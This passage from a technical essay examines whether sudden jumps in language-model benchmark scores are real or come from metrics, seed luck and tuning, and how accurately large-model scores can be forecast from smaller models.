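The length of the answer is now part of the constant c. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line against log N, and the measured rates fell close to such lines on three tests. HumanEval asks for short computer programs that must pass automatic checks, Date Understanding asks the model to work out a date, and Emoji Movie asks it to name a film from a row of emojis. The version of Emoji Movie used here excluded films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model that samples thousands of answers would sometimes guess those titles by luck.

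Two methods were used to predict the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter model from those of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. One fitted a single curve to the whole test. The other fitted a curve to each question and averaged the predictions. Where the small models had too few successes, it also used the loss on the reference answer.

| Test | Measured | Predicted from one curve | Predicted question by question |
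|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on a mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The abstract highlights the best of these forecasts, which was off by 0.05% of the measured value. The question-by-question forecast for Emoji Movie was off by 19%. All of the forecasts also extrapolate only a short way, because the largest model had just 1.6 times the parameters of the next one, or about 2.6 times the training compute. They are therefore weak evidence about a 100-fold jump, but they show that models with scores near zero can still follow a measurable trend.

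Some other tasks did not follow this trend. Hu and colleagues ran eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must infer a deliberately odd pattern from four examples, with 20 questions per task. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster as models grew, rather than following the straight line that the formula implies. On the other three, the curves had gaps because the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts on some measurements.

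Neither of Schaeffer's two main causes explains this acceleration, because the researchers used one strict metric throughout and had very fine resolution. The need to get several steps right doesn't explain it either. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows its own power law, the hardest step eventually limits progress, and the combined success rate grows more slowly than the formula implies. They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation) able to do the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two circuits fits their data better, but it has more constants to adjust, and they describe their check of the idea as superficial.

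PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will usually pass within a few tries. The developer in the running example has a four-option test, so repeated sampling wouldn't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

### Why multiple-choice scores also jump

A letter is a single token, so L is 1 and p^L equals p. Wei and colleagues had already made this objection in 2022. They accepted that exact match can hide gradual gains on long answers, but called metrics "at best an incomplete explanation" because thresholds also appear on classification tasks.

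Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice accuracy is discontinuous. A model gets no credit for a question until the right option overtakes all the others, and then it gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this kind of benchmark as applying a cutoff to a hidden continuous score. As the hidden score rises steadily, the recorded result can stay at zero and then jump to one.

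This view explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. Questions of different difficulty have their cutoffs at different model sizes, as facts of different frequency do, so the average score rises gradually. Suppose the cutoffs of 1,000 questions are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a 100-fold range of model sizes. A tenfold increase within that range then adds half of the total gain, with no sudden step. The whole test jumps only if many questions have their cutoffs at about the same size.

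Questions can cross the threshold together when they all require the same skill, such as answering by letter in the OLMES tests. The threshold then depends on the test format, as Schaeffer's view implies, but it also reflects something the small model can't yet do. The discontinuity of the metric therefore answers only part of the objection.

### Whether the hidden progress predicts the jump

The best early evidence that models improve before their scores do comes from Wei and colleagues, who defend emergence. They found that loss was already falling on all six of their BIG-Bench tasks while the smaller LaMDA models still scored near chance. However, the details of this evidence are less favourable to the view that the threshold comes from how answers are scored.

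On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave fewer probabilities close to zero. Loss, like the Brier score, can therefore improve without the model learning anything about the answers. In the LaMDA models, accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.

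The other three tasks required written answers, and on these the loss bent at the scale where the score began to rise. In his blog post, Wei points to the clearest case, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. If the loss bends, a developer who extends a line through the small models' losses will expect the rise too late. Wei also mentions tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. Under the p^L model, a score rises whenever p rises, so a real fall in the score means that p fell too.

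The metric view remains disputed because of cases like these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, agrees with Berti and colleagues that the choice of metric explains only some thresholds.

Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use their loss analysis to predict the scale at which a score would rise. In Quanta Magazine (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar criticism of Schaeffer's paper. She said it doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense.

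I think that criticism is right about what the paper achieved, but it doesn't make the hidden progress useless.

Even when accuracy is flat across three models, a falling loss on correct answers and a widening gap between right and wrong options give a developer a reason to train one more model before giving up on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly advise using continuous metrics for forecasting, or collecting enough test data to measure a strict metric accurately at small scale.

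### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Wei also argues that strict metrics are often the ones that matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to measure whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, illustrates this with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the athlete has a hurdle to clear. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because a long chain of reasoning can fail at any step.

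This reply successfully rebuts the claim that thresholds are unreal. If users need whole answers, a model that goes from 3% to 59% has become useful to them, however smoothly its token probabilities rose. But the reply doesn't show that the change was unforeseeable. A developer can track progress with a continuous metric and use a strict one to decide whether the model is good enough, as long as the relation between the two is known. Wei agrees that a smooth metric that predicted the strict one would be very significant, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. The forecasts by Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that such prediction is possible, over a short range of model sizes.

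For many tasks that relation is hard to find. According to Windows on Theory, people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. In an addition problem with a five-digit answer, the evaluator can score each digit. A proof or a large program has no such obvious parts, and the loss on one reference solution may be misleading when many different solutions are correct.

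Researchers also disagree about which metrics really give partial credit. Wei and colleagues still saw jumps under partial-credit metrics including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in reference answers. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that both are sharp metrics. In their simulations, scores fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, and a three-word answer contains no four-word sequence. These flaws weaken the counterexample but don't remove it, since the jumps also appeared under BLEURT, a metric in which a trained model rates how well an answer matches the reference.

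### Errors that depend on one another

The formula p^L assumes that a model's errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is false, but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the reported thresholds.

Dependence between token errors can greatly change exact-match scores. A model that gets 30% of tokens right on average gets 0.2% of five-token answers right if its errors are independent. If it instead gets every token right on 30% of the questions and every token wrong on the rest, it gets 30% of the answers right. Token edit distance averages 3.5 in both cases. A test that mixes easy and hard questions pushes results towards the second case, which raises small models' exact-match scores and makes the threshold less sharp.

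Experiments on long, repetitive tasks show a different departure from the formula. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to shift letters along the alphabet, add integers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models worked without outside tools on problems of varying length. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy would decline exponentially with length. The results did not fit that pattern for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short problems and then collapsed as the problems got longer.

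They describe the collapse with an error rate per step that grows with the length N of the problem:

accuracy = e^(−βN), where β = β0 × a^(N−1)

β0 is the error rate on a problem of one step, and a is the factor by which each extra step raises the rate. Take β0 = 0.001 and a = 1.03, a value within the range they found. Accuracy is then 81% at 50 steps and 15% at 100, whereas a constant error rate would give 95% and 90%. Other curves with a similar shape fit about as well, so the data establish the collapse but not this exact formula or its cause.

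In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also found that the formula for independent errors did not fit well, using eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up over a long input until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, which has two adjustable constants, fit most of the tasks but failed completely on one.

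Both studies varied the length of the task for a fixed model, while Schaeffer's argument fixes the length and varies the model. They therefore do not contradict its main point, that an exact-match score can rise steeply while the underlying errors fall smoothly. Their findings also matter less for short answers. At five steps, even the largest growth factor that Hou and colleagues fitted, 1.10, raises the error rate per step by less than half, which is consistent with the roughly geometric decline in GPT-3's arithmetic. On answers of 50 or 100 tokens, an exact-match rate calculated from the average token probability could be very inaccurate, so evaluators have to measure a small model's rate directly.

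## The view that training luck and tuning decide what a small model shows

According to the third explanation, a small model that scores at chance might have learned the skill if it had been trained with a different seed or a better learning rate. The first two explanations assume that one training run is representative of what models of its size can do.

### Runs that learn a skill and runs that miss it

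Plots of score against scale usually contain one run per size, so they can't show how much runs of the same size differ. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers on two tasks, using 250 random seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model received two numbers and had to list every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, the answer's digits were in reverse order, and the prompt included labels to help the model line up the digits. The researchers varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the width of each layer.

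For counting, the training examples had lengths of up to 30 and the test examples had a length of 60. For addition, the lengths were up to 35 in training and 40 in testing. A model could therefore do well only if it had learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it was trained on.

At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one from runs that handled the longer examples well and one from runs that mostly failed. The researchers then plotted ordinary scaling curves, each using a single seed number at every size. For some seeds the score stayed low and then jumped, and for others it climbed almost in a straight line, although the data and settings were identical. Each curve is in effect a series of separate random draws, because the starting weights a seed produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a larger one. The curve jumps wherever one draw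 comes from the failed cluster and the next from the successful one.

On addition, the most common score across runs jumped at a certain width or depth, much as emergent abilities do, while the average score rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues counted every run above 20% accuracy as a success. The share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually across the size where the most common score jumped.

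An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that on a four-option test successful runs score 60% and failed runs score 25%. A run succeeds 10% of the time at the smallest of three sizes, 40% of the time at the middle size and 90% of the time at the largest. Averaged over many runs, the scores would be 28.5%, 39% and 56.5%, a fairly steady rise. A developer who trains one model per size would instead see one of these patterns:

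| Scores, smallest to largest | Probability | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 60% | 49% | Threshold at the largest size |
| 25%, 60%, 60% | 32% | Threshold at the middle size |
| 25%, 25%, 25% | 5% | No ability at any size |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 4% | Ability at every size |
| Any pattern with a fall | 10% | Larger models sometimes do worse |

Repeating the runs would correct this impression, but rare successes take many repetitions to find. At the smallest size, the developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Luck affects the large model too, since a developer usually trains only one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs both the probability that a run will produce the skill and the score if it does.

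### Minimum capacity and typical success

The smallest network that can learn a skill may be well below the size at which most runs learn it. In the counting experiments, no one-layer network of any width could handle the longer examples, though all were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On addition, a cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly when networks reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (units that each draw on earlier tokens differently). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger.

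In the invented example, the smallest model is large enough to succeed, yet nine in ten developers who trained one model of that size would see it fail. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model is too small, though repeated failures are better evidence. If 200 seeds all fail, each run's chance of success is probably below 1.5%, at least for that recipe and amount of training.

Adding capacity didn't always make success more likely. As the researchers widened four-layer networks on the counting task, the average score first fell and then recovered. It fell because fewer runs succeeded (here, scored above 50% accuracy), even though the successful runs scored higher as the networks widened. The same effect might explain some of the cases Wei mentions in which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise, but the evidence comes from one simple task.

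These results support part of the view that some abilities appear only above a certain scale. A network below the minimum capacity for a skill can't learn it, and a successful run can do something a failed one can't. But if each size is trained only once, a jump in the curve doesn't reliably locate that minimum.

The results also count against the idea that scoring rules create all thresholds. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test examples. The runs still formed two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that gradual change can underlie a sudden jump, but here the gradual change is in the share of runs that succeed, which a better metric can't measure from one run.

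### Tests on language models

Training a language model from scratch hundreds of times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In each, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of 10% MMLU questions and 90% news text. According to the paper's main text, they did this 80 times for each model, with different random weights each time, but an appendix gives the number as 20 for the larger model.

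The smaller model's MMLU scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. The runs near 0% scored well below chance because they failed to produce answers in the required format. The larger model scored around 25% or higher in every run. More MMLU data helped the smaller model in a similar way. Most of its runs scored near 0% when MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, but all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher when they made up more than 20%.

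The smaller model's two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss across runs had only one peak, so a developer who watched only training loss would probably not have noticed which runs had missed the skill.

This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary small models than it may appear. The lower layers kept what they had learned in the original pretraining, so the results show how luck affects relearning a skill, which may differ from learning it from scratch. The models differed in training as well as size, because the larger one made five passes through the data and the smaller one made two. Finally, the unsuccessful runs failed at the answer format, which can't happen under the lettered scoring that Hendrycks and colleagues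 used.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on artificial English sentences and tested whether they could turn statements into questions. The correct question for "The dog that can swim will bark" is "Will the dog that can swim bark?", which moves the main auxiliary verb. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead gets every test sentence wrong. When the training text mostly encouraged the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so luck mattered more in the larger models in this case.

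Later work found similar randomness in models trained on ordinary text. *PolyPythias* is a public collection of 50 complete pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used models of the same sizes, also with ten seeds each, and found that some capabilities appear suddenly, at random points in training, when a model learns the attention patterns the task requires. This partly answers the objection that the Qwen models were not trained from scratch. But ten seeds are too few to measure a success rate well. If five of the ten runs succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

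### How much full pretraining runs vary

Most repeated pretraining runs end with nearly the same loss. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), three runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens differed by at most 0.064% in validation loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a standard deviation in loss of 0.0027 across seeds for a 50-million-parameter model trained on about 6 billion tokens. The loss was near 3, so the standard deviation is roughly 0.1% of it.

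Benchmark scores vary more, and how much depends on the test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in accuracy among eight 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when they saw the data in the same order. Scores on HellaSwag were relatively stable.

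Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed figures in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights. The table gives results from the end of training.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.1 points |
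| MMLU, cloze scoring | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.1 points |
| MMLU, lettered scoring | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.5 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.8 points |

On lettered MMLU, all ten models were still near chance, so a single unlucky run can't explain the low scores. Luck could still have played a part, because ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. But Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same mixture, and its scores jumped at around 800 billion tokens on both accuracy and a continuous metric. This suggests that the ten smaller models needed more training, more parameters or both. With only one larger run, we can't tell how much the timing of the jump would vary with the seed.

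The 50 smaller runs had similar results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that their accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. It identifies only two outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss spiked suddenly. On four harder tests, including ARC-Challenge, models of every size performed at chance. These results are evidence against a strong version of the luck view, in which small models often acquire hard skills by luck.

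Models with similar scores can still get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of models that differed only in seed, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. On two tests where accuracy was similar across seeds, agreement was only about 0.5. A developer could therefore get a reliable average score from one small model and still be wrong about which questions other models of that size can answer.

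*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models from the same collection, with five seeds per size, and found the largest differences between seeds in the smallest models and on rare words. The larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. This fits a suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that skills compete for a small model's limited capacity and that the seed influences which ones it learns.

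Some training runs also fail completely. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight small models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the worst run's loss was about 0.7 higher than that of the five good runs, far more than ordinary seed variation. The batch size was only 16, which may have made training less stable than in most of the other studies.

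Larger models can be more vulnerable to this kind of failure. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), none of the 20 seeds at any model size diverged (had a loss that rose sharply and stayed high) when trained on clean text. When the researchers added noise to the text, only some seeds diverged, and larger models were more sensitive to the noise.

Few developers can afford to repeat a training run many times, especially at large sizes. *ReScraper* (2026) followed the common practice of measuring seed variation only at its smallest model size, 400 million parameters, where five seeds had a standard deviation of 0.004 around an overall score of 0.154. Comparing the last few checkpoints of a single run takes less compute. In ten 1-billion-parameter runs, *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that score variation among those checkpoints was a good guide to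 variation between seeds (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). But this method probably wouldn't reveal two clusters, because the last few checkpoints of a failed run would all show the same failure.

### How poor tuning hides the trend

A small run may also be unrepresentative because of its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues varied these and kept the seeds fixed. They chose combinations at random, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the lowest loss at each size and amount of data. They then checked its predictions on models of up to 268 million parameters.

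With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. The law was clear but imprecise at 64, and became accurate only at 256. These models were all trained on the same text and differed little in design, so the failures at 4 and 16 combinations came from too little tuning.

Good settings were harder to find for smaller models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. (Bits per character is a version of pretraining loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.) From these shares we can calculate the probability that at least one of several random combinations comes that close:

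| Combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99% |

The smaller model needs about four times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Even then, coming within 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard. If a token averages four characters, it allows a gap of about 0.28 in loss per token, more than half the improvement the earlier loss formula predicts from growing a model from 100 to 300 million parameters. That gap is also about 100 times the seed variation in the 50-million-parameter model above. Poor settings therefore usually raise pretraining loss much more than an unlucky seed does.

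Lourie and colleagues explain the difference by the number of settings that effectively matter. Close to the best combination, the share of combinations whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly

(ε/w)^(γ/2)

where w describes how widely losses are spread and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. After M random attempts, the best is likely to be among the top 1/M of combinations. Setting the share equal to 1/M gives the typical gap that remains:

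ε ≈ w × M^(−2/γ)

Trying 16 times as many combinations cuts the gap to a quarter if γ is 4, and to 1/256 if γ is 1. In the experiments, γ fell to about 1 as models grew, so a short search was enough for the larger models but left small ones well short of their best.

Poor tuning makes small models look worse than they could, because a limited search can miss the lowest achievable loss but can't go below it. It also makes their results look erratic, because how far they fall short depends on which settings someone happened to try. For example, the loss formula predicts 3.44, 2.91 and 2.53 for the developer's three models. If poor settings add 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15, the measured losses become 3.74, 2.96 and 2.68. The improvement from the first model to the second then looks like a breakthrough, and the improvement from the second to the third looks like a slowdown, though the underlying trend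 is smooth.

The percentages depend on the range of settings searched. Lourie and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a developer who starts from a proven recipe should need fewer attempts. The benefit of size also depends on the architecture. The study compared two positions for the transformer's normalization layers, which keep the network's signals at a stable scale. With the older position, called post-norm, larger models became only slightly easier to tune, and many combinations of settings still ended at a clearly worse loss.

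The study gives supporters of the emergence view a reason to check whether small models would pass a supposed threshold with better settings. It doesn't refute loss thresholds like the one Du and colleagues found, because a better-tuned model reaches a lower loss and may cross the threshold at a smaller size. Lourie and colleagues themselves assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal. The study is also compatible with the argument that all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress, but it shows that a continuous metric isn't enough by itself. Pretraining loss is continuous, yet the trend was still invisible with 4 combinations of settings per size. Even with thorough tuning, their long-range forecasts from small models were unstable.

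The developer with three scores of 25% could test for both kinds of bad luck at the smallest size by repeating the run with new seeds and several learning rates. If some runs scored clearly above chance, the original score was unrepresentative. If all the runs stayed at chance, the developer would have better evidence about models of that size, but it wouldn't rule out success by a model with 100 billion parameters. If the skill requires a loss of 2.2 and the formula's predictions describe well-tuned runs, no choice of seed or settings is likely to bring any of the three small models to that loss.

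## Can a large model's score be predicted from smaller models?

The three explanations of thresholds differ first on whether forecasting can work. Forecasts so far have had mixed results, with average errors ranging from under 2 percentage points to over 30.

### Fitting the score to compute

The direct method relates the score to training compute with a single formula. OpenAI used it in 2023 to forecast GPT-4's coding ability. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of smaller models' pass rates on the programming test HumanEval, and extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The overall trend was smooth, though results on some individual problems did not improve steadily. The logarithm of zero is undefined,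 so this fit needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally.

Krajewski's team, at Apple, proposes a similar formula for accuracy in general:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. This is the same S-shaped curve that Hu and colleagues fitted to success rates, with compute in place of parameters. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy first needs a correction for guessing:

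corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

Suppose a model family scores 32.5% on a four-option test at 10^20 FLOP and 40% at 10^21. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 10% and 20%, and their negative natural logarithms are 2.30 and 1.61, a drop of 30%. If each further tenfold increase in compute cuts the negative logarithm by another 30%, the formula predicts a corrected score of 46% at 10^23 FLOP, which is a raw score of 59%.

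The team ran 130 training experiments, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. To check the formula, they fitted it to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula, with six constants instead of two, did slightly worse.

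These forecasts are accurate, but they cover only a small increase in compute. The developer in the running example wants to forecast from 1.2 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a 10,000-fold increase.

They also start above the floor. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because these scores were noisy and disturbed the fit. That rule would exclude all of the developer's data. Keeping the three scores of 25% wouldn't help, since the correction turns each into zero. The researchers report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task.

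That threshold depends on the training text. The main experiments used a mixture with 15% code and 10% maths. The team also trained a second set of models on web text alone, with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Their scores on code and maths tests stayed at chance, while their scores on eight other tests rose more than 10 points above chance and followed the formula. The web-text models therefore showed no trend from which to predict code or maths scores at larger scale, though they may have needed different training text rather than more compute.

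### Going through the loss on the answers

The two-step method first uses scale to predict a continuous metric, the loss on the correct answers, and then converts that loss into accuracy. Meta used it in 2024 to forecast Llama 3's score on one test, ARC-Challenge.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to eight multiple-choice tests. The small models, called a ladder, came in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They were used to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones.

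Their task loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer's text, divided by its length in bytes. For each test they fitted this loss with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for pretraining loss. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, which we can write as

accuracy(L) = c + h/(1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

Here c is the score of a very weak model, usually near chance, and h is the distance the curve climbs as loss falls. L0 is the loss at the midpoint of the climb, and k sets how steep the climb is. The team fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. They added one artificial point, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, to keep the fit from failing on tests where the ladder models did badly.

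The average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. On four tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, both forecasts were within 2 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, about 17% too low, because the first step had overestimated the task loss. The two target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, which used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so this was a much harder extrapolation than a 6.7-fold one.

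However, the choice of tests made prediction easier. The team used cloze scoring because, it says, models can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. It also left out two tests with noisier results. A forecast of MMLU with lettered answers from the same small models would have started from scores near chance.

The best intermediate measure also varied from test to test. When the team replaced task loss with loss on ordinary web text, the forecast error on ARC-Challenge for the smaller target fell from 17% to 1.4% of the actual score, but the error on MMLU for the larger target rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A forecaster has to choose between the two kinds of loss before the large model exists. Forecasters can get some warning from the small models, since forecasts were worse on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more between its last checkpoints (a correlation of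 0.82 across ten tests).

The two teams disagree about which method is better. Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy in one step from parameters and tokens, and were off by more than 30 points on average. Krajewski and colleagues found the one-step method more accurate on their own models, with an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. They argue that the second step amplifies errors from the first. But their two-step fits matched the training data less well on average, which may explain part of the gap. The teams used different formulas and training recipes and extrapolated over different distances, so neither result shows that one method is better in general.

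### A worked prediction, above the floor and on it

Suppose the developer measures task loss on two four-option tests and, for simplicity, gets the same losses on both. With 20 tokens per parameter throughout, the loss follows

L = 0.50 + 0.80 × (N/100 million)^(−0.25)

On test A the small models score above chance. On test B they don't. All the numbers are invented.

| Parameters | Task loss | Score on test A | Score on test B |
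|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.30 | 31% | 25% |
| 300 million | 1.11 | 38% | 25% |
| 1 billion | 0.95 | 49% | 25% |
| 100 billion | 0.64 (predicted) | 77% (predicted) | 29% to 82% (predicted) |

For test A, a curve rising from 25% to 100% with k = 5 and L0 = 0.8 passes through all three points. It gives 77% at a loss of 0.64.

For test B, many curves fit equally well. With k = 20, the midpoint L0 could be 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. All three curves stay within one point of 25% at the small models' losses, but at a loss of 0.64 they give 82%, 48% and 29%. Adding the artificial point doesn't help, because all three curves reach almost exactly 100% at zero loss. Fitting software would still return a single curve, but its position would depend mostly on noise in the three scores.

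The loss forecast is equally good in both cases, but on test B the developer doesn't know at what loss the models start getting answers right. Du and colleagues couldn't have learned this from their smaller runs either. To find out, the developer needs models past that point or a way to raise the small models' scores above the floor, such as the fine-tuning discussed in the next section.

Other developers' models might supply the missing part of the curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) infer a shared scale of capability from the benchmark scores of public models. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the method assumes that equally capable models get about the same score on a test, whatever their family. The developer could fit the S-shaped curve to public models that already pass test B, then use its small models to estimate how much compute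 the new family needs to match their capability.

This method can locate a threshold only if somebody else's models have already crossed it. Wu and Lo (2024) object in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that most such forecasts include models beyond the threshold in the fit. The shared scale may also mislead if the developer's training text is unusual, as the models trained on web text that scored at chance on code suggest.

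### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

Successful forecasts show that some scores are predictable, without showing how many. In their 2025 study of 46 tasks, Lourie and colleagues checked whether each score followed a simple formula in the loss x on held-out text:

score = b + a × e^(c × x)

Eighteen tasks did, and the other 28 fell into five patterns. On some, scores got worse as loss improved (inverse scaling), and on others they changed direction at least once. Some tasks improved too erratically for a useful fit, and some showed no trend. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then rose along an S-shaped curve, a pattern the study calls breakthrough scaling.

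Other methods might predict more than 39% of the tasks. The study counted breakthrough tasks as failures because they followed an S-shaped curve, but the two-step method fits that shape. The study also used loss on general text, which may be a worse guide to performance on a task than loss on the task's answers. The tasks and models all came from one earlier study, by Gadre and colleagues (2024), so the share could be quite different for other tasks or larger models. Gadre and colleagues had reported that the average error over many tasks follows loss closely, so the same data can support a forecast of an average score even though most individual tasks remain hard to predict.

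The trend can also depend on the text used to measure loss, even when the models and their answers stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss when it was measured on program code. On the conversational test CoQA, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better.

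Changes in the test setup had similar effects. The researchers compared Gadre's results on ten tasks with those of a second project that had trained on some of the same text. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the other project's. The projects differed in model architecture, prompts, task format and number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's results showed no trend, probably because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Developers therefore can't assume that a task's scores will be predictable in their own setup just because another project could predict them.

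### The part played by wrong options

One reason for these irregularities is specific to multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how evaluators compute accuracy from a model's probabilities. Evaluators convert the log-likelihood of the right option into a probability, divide it by the total probability of all the options, and check whether the right option has the largest share.

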